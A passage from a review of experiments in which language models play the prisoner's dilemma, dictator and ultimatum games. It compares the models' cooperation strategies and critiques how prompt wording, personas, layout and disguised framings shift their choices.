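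|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | Forgiver |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Grim trigger |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82 | 100 | 0 | 2 | 42 | Win-stay, lose-shift (loosely) |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 54 | 100 | Between Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 100 | 26 | 98 | 56 | Generous tit-for-tat (loosely) |

All five models always kept cooperating after both players had cooperated, and only Llama ever cooperated right after the other player had defected on it. The models differ mainly in what they do after that.

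Against the program that defects in round one and then always cooperates, Claude would retaliate once, and GPT-4o would defect for the rest of the game. GPT-5 would defect for about two rounds on average, since it has a 54% chance of returning to cooperation each round. Gemini's chance is 2%, so it would rarely return within ten rounds. Llama would ignore the defection about a quarter of the time. Like GPT-4, GPT-4o therefore never forgives a defection, but this isn't typical of models in general.

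The labels for Gemini and Llama are rough. Gemini's 42% cooperation rate after mutual defection is closer to the 0% of grim trigger than to the 100% of win-stay, lose-shift, and Pal and colleagues label the same rate approximate grim trigger in another experiment. They also ran the models at settings that make answers nearly deterministic, so 50 identical answers show little more than that a model is consistent for this one prompt. GPT-5 ran at high reasoning effort, while GPT-4o and Llama had to answer immediately, which may explain some of the differences.

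### A single round with a stranger

Pal and colleagues also described the game as a single round with no further interaction. Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated in 50 attempts, Gemini cooperated in 8, and Llama cooperated in all 50.

Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 open with cooperation only when more rounds will follow. A player who wanted the other to do well would also cooperate in a single round, as would one who disliked being ahead and expected the other to cooperate. Llama opens with cooperation even when no rounds will follow, so its opening cooperation can't be a bid for cooperation in return.

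Even a selfish player has reason to cooperate in a single round if it also believes that the other player will make the same choice, perhaps because both are copies of one model. It then expects each player to get 3 points if it cooperates and 1 point if it defects. Za and colleagues (ICML 2026) found that models do cooperate with a stranger whom they expect to choose as they do. This isn't reciprocity, because the stranger hasn't done anything to reciprocate. Cooperation between two copies of a model is therefore weak evidence of reciprocity.

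### Why Forgiver fails once the game can end

Pal and colleagues then checked whether each strategy is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no opponent can earn more against it than a copy of it does. They call a strategy a "partner" if it is a Nash equilibrium and cooperates fully with its copy. In a game that never ends, all five models' strategies are partners. If each round has a 1% chance of being the last, only GPT-4o's and Llama's still are.

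Claude's Forgiver fails because of an opponent who always defects. Forgiver cooperates in round one, retaliates in round two, and then returns to cooperation because both players have just defected. The opponent's points go:

5, 1, 5, 1, 5, 1, …

A payoff of 5 followed by 1 averages 3 per round, the same as mutual cooperation, so the opponent gains nothing by defecting in an endless game. If the game can end, defecting can gain the opponent more, because the 5 comes first and the game may be over before the 1 arrives.

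Let w be the chance that the game ends after any given round, and let d = 1 − w be the chance that it continues. Over each pair of rounds, the defector gains 2 points in the first and loses 2 in the second, but reaches the second only with probability d:

gain per pair = 2 − 2d = 2w

Adding up all the pairs, each weighted by the chance of reaching it, gives:

total gain = 2w / (1 − d²) = 2 / (1 + d)

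This is above zero for any chance of ending, so Forgiver is no longer an equilibrium. But the gain is small when w is small. With w = 0.01, the game lasts 100 rounds on average and mutual cooperation earns 300 points, while always defecting earns about 301. If the chance of ending is one half, mutual cooperation earns 6 points and always defecting earns 7.33. GPT-5's strategy has the same weakness, because it also always cooperates after mutual defection.

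The failure is partly a coincidence of the payoffs. If d is the chance of another round, Forgiver resists a defector as long as 5 + d ≤ 3 + 3d, which under the standard payoffs is true only when the game is certain to continue. With the payoffs that Akata and colleagues used, the condition is 10 + 5d ≤ 8 + 8d, so Forgiver holds up as long as the chance of ending is at most one third. Calling Claude's strategy irrational because it isn't an equilibrium would therefore exaggerate a difference of one point in 300.

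### Changing the chance of ending

Cooperation can't survive between selfish players when the chance of ending exceeds one half. No memory-one strategy punishes a defector more severely than grim trigger, which leaves the defector with 5 points once and 1 point in each later round. When the chance of ending is above one half, those payoffs are worth more than steady cooperation.

Pal and colleagues added a sentence that gave the chance of the game ending as 1%, 10%, 20% or 50%. Claude played Forgiver every time. To measure how exploitable Forgiver was, they generated a million random memory-one opponents and counted those that earned more against it than Forgiver earns against itself. The share was 2% when the chance of ending was 1%, 22% when it was 10%, 50% when it was 20%, and 100% when it was 50%.

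GPT-5 adjusted more sensibly. After exploiting the other player, it returned to cooperation 86% of the time when the game was unlikely to end and 18% of the time when the chance of ending was one half. Gemini opened with cooperation less often as the chance of ending rose. Llama switched from generous tit-for-tat to grim trigger when the prompt gave any chance of ending, even 1%, and hardly changed as the chance rose further. It seems to have reacted to the mention of a possible ending and not to its probability.

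The figures for Gemini and GPT-4o are less reliable because the raw counts and estimated probabilities that Pal and colleagues report for them don't match. According to the counts, GPT-4o cooperated after mutual defection 34% of the time when the chance of the game ending was 1%, but the estimated probability is 82%. Gemini's falling rate of opening cooperation appears in both sets of figures.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, varied the chance of ending in actual games. They put two copies each of Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and ten classic strategies in a tournament with five phases. After each phase, strategies that scored above average gained copies and weaker ones lost them. This table shows how often the two models cooperated:

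| Chance that the game ends after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

When the game had a 75% chance of ending after each round, Gemini switched to defecting. In theory, a selfish player should do this whenever that chance is above one half. GPT-4o mini cooperated more than before and died out by the third phase, while Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16.

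Payne and Alloui-Cros also had the models explain each move. They argue, partly because Gemini mentioned the length of the game far more often than GPT-4o mini did, that this reasoning shaped the decisions. The link is plausible, but a model could produce an explanation that fits a move it would have made anyway. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and the surviving opponents changed from phase to phase, so small differences in these rates mean little. The contrast between 2% and 96% is far too large to be explained this way.

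### Changing the payoffs and the length of memory

In another test, Pal and colleagues gradually raised x, the number of points a player gained by defecting whatever the other player did, from 0 to 10. Mutual cooperation gave each player 10 points and mutual defection gave each x. If only one player defected, the defector got 10 + x and the cooperator got 0. When x is 10, mutual defection gives as many points as mutual cooperation, so there is no longer any reason to cooperate.

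A player who always defects against Forgiver averages 5 + x in this game, which is more than 10 once x is above 5. Claude played Forgiver up to x = 9, where a persistent defector would average 14 points against Claude and Claude would average 4.5. Claude switched to tit-for-tat at x = 10.

Gemini and GPT-5 became less cooperative as the cost x rose, as expected. GPT-4o switched from win-stay, lose-shift to grim trigger at x = 2 and mostly kept that strategy at higher costs. Llama's forgiveness did not clearly depend on the cost. After the other player defected on it, Llama cooperated 26% of the time at x = 2, 60% at x = 3, 10% at x = 5 and 94% at x = 10. Its "generosity" therefore doesn't look like a considered trade-off between maintaining cooperation and losing points.

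Pal and colleagues also showed the models the last two rounds instead of one, and this changed Claude's strategy substantially. If the other player had defected on it two rounds earlier, Claude now defected in all 50 attempts even when both had cooperated since. The one exception was when Claude had already retaliated and the other player was cooperating again, and then Claude always cooperated. It also punished a persistent defector for two rounds instead of one, so that the opponent's points would go:

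5, 1, 1, 5, 1, 1, …

Always defecting against Claude's two-round strategy averages 2.33 points a round, well below the 3 points for mutual cooperation. A player who always defects would gain only if the chance of the game ending after each round were above about 38%. Claude's strategy is an equilibrium when the game practically never ends, and it doesn't have Forgiver's weakness. Llama moved in the opposite direction, mostly defecting only after two betrayals in a row. An opponent who always defected would average about 3.67 points a round against it.

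The name "Forgiver" therefore describes Claude's answers to one kind of prompt, and a single round of history may not be enough to show how a model plays. *The Memory Curse*, a paper from May 2026, reports that longer recall erodes cooperation. Claude's answers suggest one way this could happen. When a longer record included an old, unpunished defection, Claude defected even after a round of mutual cooperation. Longer recall doesn't reduce cooperation in every model, though. In the 100-round games of Fontana and colleagues, the full history eventually made Llama 2 more cooperative.

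### Tournaments

Pal and colleagues calculated how the five strategies would score against one another in 15 conditions. Claude won 12 of the tournaments in which each strategy also played against a copy of itself, and 11 of those in which it didn't. They conclude that Forgiver succeeds among language models.

This result reflects the other players more than Forgiver. In the basic tournament, constant mutual cooperation would earn a total of 15 points per round across the five pairings. GPT-5 came first with 14.9793, Claude got 14.9792, and Gemini came last with 14.55. None of the five defects persistently, so Forgiver never meets the kind of opponent it is weak against. The result was also calculated from the models' answers, not recorded from games they played.

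In Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, language models played against 240 classical strategies. Each game either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round. The models reportedly matched or outperformed the best strategies, and they tended to cooperate first and retaliate against defection, though they sometimes left a defection unpunished.

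These results are hard to build on because Singh and colleagues don't name the models. They also count wins, which is a poor measure in this game. Tit-for-tat can never outscore its opponent in a match, yet it won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments on total points.

The comparison with people contradicts itself. The introduction describes the models as slower than people to adapt when an opponent changes strategy, but in the results the models recover in 3.7 rounds and people in 5.4. The experiment also had only ten human participants, too few to settle the question.

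### Twenty-five models in ten pooled games

In Affonso's main result, cooperation ranges from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time. These rates are averages over ten games, although a summary diagram labels them as prisoner's dilemma rates. Four of the games are versions of the prisoner's dilemma, and three are public goods games, in which players pay into a shared pot. The others involve a shared resource, a restaurant bill split equally, and a bar that is only worth visiting when it isn't crowded. It isn't obvious which choice in the bar game counts as cooperative.

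Affonso also calculated how often each model cooperated right after the other player had cooperated and right after the other had defected. Here are the figures for seven of the models, in percent:

| Model | Overall | After the other cooperated | After the other defected | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.9 | 91.7 | 4.1 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
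| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0 | 88.7 | 8.8 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 77.5 | 2.8 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7 | 62.8 | 0.4 | 30.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Most of the 25 models cooperated much more after the other player cooperated than after the other player defected, which is reciprocal behaviour. GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash defected almost regardless of what the other player did.

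The overall rates aren't directly comparable, because the models faced different opponents. The nine most capable models, which Affonso calls frontier models, played only fixed programs. The 16 smaller ones, including GPT-5 Nano, also played each other. Opus 4.6's opponents had cooperated in 72% of the rounds it responded to, compared with 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model.

That difference accounts for nearly half of the gap between the two. After round one, Opus cooperated about 68% of the time and Haiku about 37%. If Haiku had faced Opus's mix of opponents' moves and kept its own response rates (68.5% after cooperation and 5.1% after defection), it would have cooperated about 51% of the time. This estimate is rough, since many opponents react to how a model treats them. GPT-5 Nano's low cooperation rate can't be explained this way, because it defected even after the other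 player had cooperated.

### Grudges and the odd case of Llama

Affonso sorts the models into types such as strict reciprocators and grudge-holders. A grudge-holder cooperates more than 60% of the time after cooperation and less than 3% after defection. GPT-4.1 meets this definition, but Affonso lists it as a strict reciprocator.

The larger problem is that the cooperation rate after a defection can't identify a grudge. Tit-for-tat never cooperates right after the other player defects, so it would count as a grudge-holder even though it cooperates again as soon as the other player does. In the notation above, grim trigger and tit-for-tat differ only after DC, when the player has defected and the other has cooperated. Affonso's rate after cooperation combines DC with CC, which hides that difference.

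The Gemini 3 models are described as holding grudges, but their figures are close to those expected from tit-for-tat with a defection in round ten. A player using that strategy would cooperate after cooperation in eight of the nine rounds after the first, or about 89% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash did so 84% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 78%. The remaining gap may come from grudges or from the games that aren't prisoner's dilemmas.

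Pooling may also explain why Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after defection (22.2%) than after cooperation (14.3%), a pattern that led Affonso to call the model "anti-reciprocal". In Pal and colleagues' experiment, the same model always cooperated after mutual cooperation.

A model can look anti-reciprocal without reacting to its opponents. For example, a model might cooperate 10% of the time in a game where its opponents usually cooperate, and 30% of the time in one where they usually defect. If each game lasts 100 rounds and the opponents cooperate in 80 rounds of the first and 20 of the second, the combined data show the model cooperating in 14 of the 100 rounds after an opponent cooperated and 26 of the 100 after an opponent defected. Separate rates for each game would show whether something similar happened with Llama.

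The low overall level of cooperation is harder to explain. Affonso labeled the actions with random letters and used a temperature of 1.0 and a known last round, while Pal and colleagues used the labels L and R, a temperature of zero and an open-ended game. Any of these differences could matter, and no experiment has changed them one at a time.

### Three ways to play the last round

The last round is the clearest test of motive in a repeated game. In Affonso's ten-round games, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 cooperated more than half the time even in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54% of games in round nine and in none in round ten. GPT-5 Nano defected throughout.

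The patterns only partly follow company lines. Sonnet 4.5 fell from 61% to 32%, so Anthropic's frontier models aren't uniform, and GPT-4.1 dropped from 47% to 1.5%, much like Gemini 3 Pro. Each frontier model played each opponent only once in each game, so the 56.9% for Opus 4.6 represents 41 of 72 games, and the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. The contrast with Gemini 3 Pro still holds, because that model defected at the end of all 61 of its games.

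Opus 4.6 cooperated at nearly the same rate in rounds nine and ten, so it probably kept cooperating with most of the opponents that had just cooperated. This comparison is more informative than the 57%. Affonso interprets the behavior as a sign that the models value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that they might not be applying backward induction here.

Pal and colleagues found the same thing in older models. Their five models each played one game of exactly ten rounds against every model, including themselves. GPT-5 defected only in the last round of each game. The other four cooperated in every round, even though defecting in round ten would have earned 5 points instead of 3.

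Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o never cooperated with a stranger in the single-round game, but they did cooperate in the tenth round of the repeated game, which has the same payoffs and is also followed by no further rounds. The main difference is that the other player has just cooperated nine times. This is consistent with positive reciprocity, since the models gave up 2 points for someone who had treated them well. But the history also contains nine of the model's own cooperative moves, and a language model may just be continuing the pattern.

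A researcher could separate reciprocity from pattern-following by telling the model that a random device had made the other player's earlier moves. The pattern would stay the same, but the model would have no kindness to repay.

### Developers and generations

Affonso reports that cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% across OpenAI's model generations while Google's rose. The OpenAI trend looks different when the models are arranged by size:

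| OpenAI model size | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.3 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full size | not tested | 53.7% | not tested | 23.0% | 48.4% |
| Mini | 50.3% | 38.5% | 6.3% | not tested | not tested |
| Nano | not tested | 15.1% | 1.5% | not tested | not tested |

Among the small models, cooperation dropped in both the mini and nano sizes. It fell eightfold from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini. The 33-fold decline that Affonso reports compares GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, a smaller class of model. A company upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would see the defection rate rise from about 50% to 94%, which is less than double, though Affonso warns that the new model would defect 33 times more often.

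Among the full-size models, GPT-5.4 cooperated about as often as GPT-4.1, within the uncertainty of the estimates, and twice as often as GPT-5.3, so cooperation did not decline steadily. Affonso describes this as a partial recovery, but nobody tested a full-size GPT-5 in the same way, so there may have been no collapse to recover from.

Cooperation rates rose over three generations of Google's Flash models, from 8.3% to 28.5% to 56.8%, but fell among the larger Pro models, from 56.2% for Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7% for the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro.

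Affonso concludes that a model's developer predicts its cooperation better than its size does, but the averages for the 25 models don't strongly support this. Grouping the models by their seven developers accounts for about 40% of the variation in cooperation, while grouping them into just two groups, the nine frontier models and the 16 smaller ones, accounts for about 36%.

Comparing the two groups also doesn't isolate the effect of model size, because the frontier models faced only fixed opponents. Four of Anthropic's six models are in the frontier group, compared with three of OpenAI's eight, so some of the apparent difference between developers may come from model size or the choice of opponents. Measuring how much would require every model to play the same opponents in the same games.

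## How wording and framing change the results

Hardly any two of the experiments so far used the same prompt, so some of their disagreements may come from wording and not from the models. Researchers can change a prompt in four main ways while the payoffs stay the same. Whether a change in behaviour counts against a stable disposition depends on whether a player with fixed preferences would have had a reason to react:

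| What changes | Example | Should a player with fixed preferences react? |
|---|---|---|
| Labels and units | Calling the moves J and F or L and R; paying in points or coins | No, unless a label has a moral meaning, as "defect" does |
| The story | Splitting a pot of money, or selling currency at a discount | Sometimes, because people also treat a gift and a sale differently |
| A goal or persona | "Be a saint" | Yes, because the player now has a different task |
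| The format of instructions or history | Prose, a bulleted list or a table | No |

Changing only labels or units is the cleanest test of wording effects, and it has altered models' behavior in odd but fairly limited ways. GPT-4 stayed unforgiving in most of the combinations of letters and units that Akata and colleagues tried, but not in two that used coins. Gemini gave away more "BTC" than "Bitcoin". Other changes in wording and framing have had much larger effects.

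### Nine sentences added to one prompt

Pal and colleagues added one sentence at a time to their neutral prompt for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They then asked the five models the same five questions as before, 50 times each. This table gives the closest known strategy for each set of answers:

| Added sentence | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
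| None | Forgiver | Win-stay, lose-shift (loosely) | Grim trigger | Between Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift | Generous tit-for-tat (loosely) |
| "Try to get more points than the other agent." | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Grim trigger |
| "Exploit the other agent as much as possible." | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect |
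| "Maximize your own number of points." | Always defect | Nearly always defect | Nearly always defect | Win-stay, lose-shift (loosely) | Grim trigger |
| "Think about winning." | Always defect | Nearly always defect | Always defect | Win-stay, lose-shift (loosely) | Grim trigger |
| "Play like a pro." | Win-stay, lose-shift | Win-stay, lose-shift (loosely) | Grim trigger | Between Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift | Grim trigger |
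| "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit." | Always cooperate | Forgiver | Always cooperate | Between Forgiver and always cooperate | Forgiver |
| "Maximize your points, keep in mind the other's welfare." | Forgiver | Mostly always cooperate | Between Forgiver and always cooperate | Forgiver | Forgiver |
| "Think about fair outcomes." | Forgiver | Nearly always cooperate | Forgiver | Forgiver | Forgiver |
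| "Be a saint." | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Forgiver |

The models mostly followed their instructions, as expected, since the system prompt in every run was "Follow specified goals". Even with the sentence about exploiting the other agent, they sometimes cooperated in the first round, as they usually do. GPT-5 did so 14% of the time and Llama 22%. Constant defection is also the correct response to "Try to get more points than the other agent", because a player who always defects never finishes behind.

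Adding the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" barely changes the goal, because the prompt already gave the total number of points as the final reward. But it made Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o defect constantly or almost constantly, which earns few points against anyone who retaliates. Two copies of Claude would earn 1 point each per round with the sentence, and 3 each without it or with a sentence asking them to keep the other's welfare in mind instead. The three models seem to have reacted to the sentence's selfish tone without working out which strategy earns the most. GPT-5 and Llama kept cooperating with a cooperative partner, so they would still earn 3 points a round against their own copies.

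After the other player had defected on them, models responded differently to the prompt "Think about fair outcomes". Gemini cooperated in 48 of 50 attempts, GPT-4o in three, GPT-5 in one, and Claude and Llama in none. Cooperating and retaliating are both reasonable readings of fairness. Retaliating once evens the score if the other player has gone back to cooperating, while cooperating immediately avoids a round of mutual defection if the other player retaliates in turn. Llama also retaliated every time when told to be a saint.

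"Play like a pro" adds no new goal to the prompt, so a stable player should ignore it. Gemini, GPT-4o and GPT-5 changed little. But Claude, which had always gone back to cooperating after defecting on a cooperative player, now did so only 10% of the time, and Llama's rate fell from 98% to zero. With this sentence in the prompt, Claude would probably defect for most of a ten-round game against the program that defects once, so the label Forgiver would no longer fit it.

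Both with no added sentence and with "Play like a pro" added, all five models always cooperated after mutual cooperation, and only Llama ever cooperated in the round after it had cooperated and the other player had defected. A model's willingness to forgive therefore depends more on wording than its willingness to return cooperation does, at least when the prompt doesn't ask it to be competitive.

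### Assigned characters

A persona is a less direct way to give a model a goal. For the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Phelps and Russell wrote fifteen role descriptions for GPT-3.5, three for each of five groups: altruistic, cooperative, competitive, selfish and control. The competitive characters included a ruthless equities trader, and the cooperative ones a community organiser. Combining each description with 30 random variations in details such as the labels of the moves and the partner's pronoun gave 450 simulated players. They faced a partner that always cooperated, one that always defected, and two that played tit-for-tat, one of which opened by defecting.

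GPT-3.5 cooperated most when playing altruistic characters, followed by the cooperative, control, selfish and competitive ones, as one would expect from a model that follows instructions. The altruistic and cooperative characters also adjusted to what the opponent did. Altruism, as economists define it, doesn't depend on how the other player behaves, so GPT-3.5 seems to have played its altruists partly as reciprocators.

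Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, gave both players in an ultimatum game a greedy, fair or selfless character. They prompted the models to answer directly, think step by step, or use theory of mind, which means working out what someone believes, wants and intends. The theory-of-mind prompts asked about the model itself, the other player, or both. Each of six models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, played ten games in each of the 45 combinations of characters and reasoning methods, for 2,700 games in total.

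The players divided 10 dollars. Unlike in the standard game, the proposer could make a new offer after a rejection, for up to five rounds, and both players got nothing only if every offer was rejected. Rejecting an early offer cost little, so a rejection here is closer to haggling than to punishment.

Fair proposers and fair responders reached a deal in every game, nearly always on the first offer. Two greedy players reached a deal 93.7% of the time. Yadav and colleagues expected a greedy proposer to open by claiming at least 70% and a greedy responder to hold out for at least 60%. No split satisfies both, so at least one player in each of these deals settled for less than expected. Greedy and selfless players generally fell short of their expected shares, even though they almost always picked a strategy that matched their character. Yadav and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences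 keeps the models from extremes.

Yadav and colleagues' main claim, that theory-of-mind reasoning brings models closer to human norms, is weaker. When they reran the analysis to account for dependence between games, the effects of the reasoning methods mostly didn't hold up, though those of the assigned characters largely did. They also chose the ranges they call "human norms" after reading earlier experiments, rather than by observing people who had been told to be greedy or selfless.

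Both experiments assign a preference. Describing a person's life has less effect, as Ma's dictator-game characters already suggested. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, had seven models play a dictator game as 60 fictional Americans, each with an age, job, education and home town. The choice of character explained about 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but at most 6% for each of the other six models. When playing a character, a model kept its usual preference for a near-equal split but gave different reasons for it. For example, an accountant character defended an offer of 45% as a balance of fairness and analysis.

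### The same persona as prose, a list or a table

A persona's layout shouldn't matter if its content stays the same. Ye, Cao and colleagues tested this in May 2026 in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, and reported a fuller analysis in October in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*. Both audits use a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, the same four models and 30 runs per condition, so the second isn't an independent replication of the first.

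The persona is a strategic player who tries to maximise long-term payoff, looks for patterns to exploit in the opponent's play, and stays competitive. Ye and colleagues wrote it as a short paragraph, a bulleted list and a two-column table. Separately, they worded the rules in standard game-theory language, in moral terms where players "cooperate fairly" or "exploit", and in terms of risk. They also presented the history as a table or as sentences, with or without summary statistics.

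This table shows how much the cooperation rate changed, in percentage points, when two copies of the same model played each other. The first two columns compare the list and the table with the paragraph, and the last two give the largest difference between any two versions:

| Model | Persona as a list | Persona as a table | Wording of the rules | Format of the history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75 | −1 | 19 | 6 |
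| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −78 | −14 | 3 | 3 (not significant) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −36 | −36 | 9 (not significant) | 14 (not significant) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −1 | −8 | 9 | 1 (not significant) |

GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98% of rounds with the paragraph and 23% with the list. The three versions differ in wording. The list puts "Stay strategic and competitive" on its own line, while the paragraph mentions competitiveness in a longer sentence. But the table contains the same line, and GPT-5.2 cooperated about as often with the table as with the paragraph, so that line alone can't explain the drop.

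The two audits measure different effects for DeepSeek, so their figures don't necessarily conflict. The May figure, about 1 point, is the difference between the paragraph and the list. The October figure, 7.7 points, is the largest gap between any two layouts, which for DeepSeek is between the paragraph and the table.

The different rules are not equivalent either. The risk version describes cooperating as "safer but vulnerable" and defecting as riskier. This is backwards, because a defector always gets at least 1 point, while a cooperator can get 0. A model that cooperated less after reading it may have been misled. The moral version raised cooperation compared with the other two, but GPT-5.2 already cooperated almost all the time with the paragraph persona, which Ye and colleagues used in this test. Most of GPT-5.2's 19-point difference is therefore probably due to the risk version.

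A small change in the opening move can produce a 75-point swing in cooperation. Suppose two copies of a model both play grim trigger and open by cooperating, so they cooperate in all ten rounds. If each copy instead opens by defecting half the time, both cooperate in round one in only a quarter of games, and in the rest both defect from round two on. The average cooperation rate drops to 27.5%, though neither copy has changed how it responds to the other's moves. Ye and colleagues report only overall cooperation rates, so we can't tell whether the list made GPT-5.2 less reciprocal or only less likely to open by cooperating.

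The comparison with fixed opponents fits this explanation. Switching from the paragraph to the list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 27 points on average against four simple programs, including tit-for-tat and an unconditional cooperator, and by 75 points when copies played each other. The effect was also larger between copies for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but smaller for DeepSeek.

The two set-ups are hard to compare, though. In May, GPT-5.2 with the table persona earned 2 points more per round against the unconditional cooperator than it did with the paragraph. Cooperating with that program earns 3 points and defecting earns 5, so the model must have defected in practically every round. Yet in the October results, two copies with the table persona cooperated in about 97% of rounds. A model has no information about its opponent in round one, so it should open the same way in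 both set-ups. The prompts probably differed in something besides the persona, which could account for part of the gap between programs and copies.

### Dividing a pot disguised as a currency trade

Cook and colleagues changed the story around the dictator game. They tested ten open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). Eight had 7 to 27 billion parameters, and the two Llama 4 models were larger. In their version of the game, the recipient could reject an offer, but the dictator then kept the whole pot, so a selfish dictator would offer nothing.

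Most models offered close to half. Gemma 3 always offered nothing, and Llama 4 Maverick usually did. The size of the pot made no real difference, but whom the model was playing for did. The following percentages are estimates from about 120 answers per model:

| Model | Advises the dictator | Told "you" are dividing the pot | Told to be "Player A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1 | 16 | 44 |
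| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6 | 29 | 51 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1 | 46 | 45 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2 | 20 | 2 |
| Phi 4 | 52 | 54 | 45 |
| OLMo 2 | 53 | 51 | 54 |

Mistral Small 3.1's 28-point gap between "you" and "Player A" is due entirely to wording, because both refer to the same role. An adviser, by contrast, might reasonably recommend a smaller gift than it would make itself, since the money belongs to someone else.

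To disguise the game further, Cook and colleagues presented it as a foreign exchange problem. A trader holds a position worth $100,000 and may offer it to an institutional buyer at a discount. If the buyer refuses, the trader sells at the full market price. The discount moves money from the trader to the buyer, as the gift does in the dictator game, so the trader earns the most by offering no discount. Both Llama 4 models chose zero in this version. The other models also tended to move towards zero as the story became more anonymous and technical, though Cook and colleagues plot these shifts without reporting averages.

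Cook and colleagues' results show that the models' giving depends on the social setting, which is also true of people. A fair person who splits a windfall equally would not give a bank half the value of a currency position, and, as Cook and colleagues point out, people give less in dictator games as the recipient becomes more distant. Their conclusion that the models' "apparent fairness is fragile" therefore goes a little further than the evidence, as does a report in Investment Executive, a financial news outlet, that AI models' behaviour is easily altered. The evidence of fragility would be stronger if the models had changed their answers while the story still had one person dividing money with another, as Mistral Small did between "you" and "Player A". Cook and colleagues also say they found the effective disguises through a lot of trial and error, so a randomly chosen story would probably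 have a smaller effect.

They also report that most models are more averse to inequality than people. The estimated weight on being ahead is roughly 1.5 to 3.7 for these models, compared with 0.4 to 0.5 for people. The models' weights shouldn't be taken literally, because a player with a weight above 1 would give up a dollar just to reduce their lead by a dollar, and the models never had that option. Equal splits only show that the weight is above 0.5, so any estimate above that depends on how tightly a model's answers cluster around half.

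### Recognising a textbook game

A model trained on thousands of pages about the dictator game may repeat common claims about the game without weighing the payoffs. Cook and colleagues found signs of this in models' explanations of their offers. Phi 4 justified a gift of 40% by saying that "offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted". Gemma 3 explained its offer of almost nothing with "I'm betting you'll accept something rather than nothing". Both arguments apply to the ultimatum game, where a rejection costs the proposer money, but in the game the models were playing, a rejection would have given the proposer the whole pot.

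The models probably matched the prompt to the most famous game that resembled it and answered as if playing that game. Because the same mistake produced both fair and self-interested answers, it is hard to read either as a preference. A model's written reasons don't always reflect what produced its answer, but these contain an error that a model working only from the rules would have been unlikely to make.

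Masking the game should reduce this kind of recall, and Cook and colleagues report that the models' reasoning referred less to the academic literature when the game looked like a currency trade. But the disguise also removed the social side of the problem. A drop to zero could mean that the model did not recall the usual answer, or that it did not identify anyone to treat fairly. Cook and colleagues don't try to separate these explanations.

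A second experiment in the same paper has no social element. The model plays a worker who gets a daily wage offer and either accepts it permanently or waits for a better one. Cook and colleagues estimated the model's patience, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the lowest wage it accepted. Many models recognised this as a standard problem in labour economics, so the researchers also presented it as the sale of an asset. The job wording made Mistral Small 3.1 look much more patient than the asset wording did, but made Phi 4 and OLMo 2 look less patient. Even with the job wording, the estimates ranged from about 0.2 to 0.8, a wider spread than we would expect if the models were all reciting one textbook answer. Recognition therefore seems to affect the choices without fully determining them.

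Masking also has critics. Gui and Toubia argued in 2023 that a model that doesn't know an experiment's design fills in the missing details itself, possibly differently for each version of the prompt. They recommend telling the model what the researchers are varying. That would help keep everything else constant, but it would also make the model more likely to recognize the experiment.

Researchers can also keep the people in the story and change the arithmetic. Dodivers and Rafai did this in the dictator game by adding a multiplier. A model can't work out what to give when each dollar becomes three just by remembering that people often give half. In the prisoner's dilemma, Pal and colleagues left out the name of the game and also tried payoffs other than the textbook ones. Ye and colleagues began their standard rules by naming the prisoner's dilemma, but not their moral and risk versions,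 so any effect of the wording in their audits could also be an effect of naming the game. For Claude Haiku 4.5, changing the wording and the naming together changed cooperation by only about 3 points, while putting its persona in a list changed it by 78.

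## How training and internal features shape the choices

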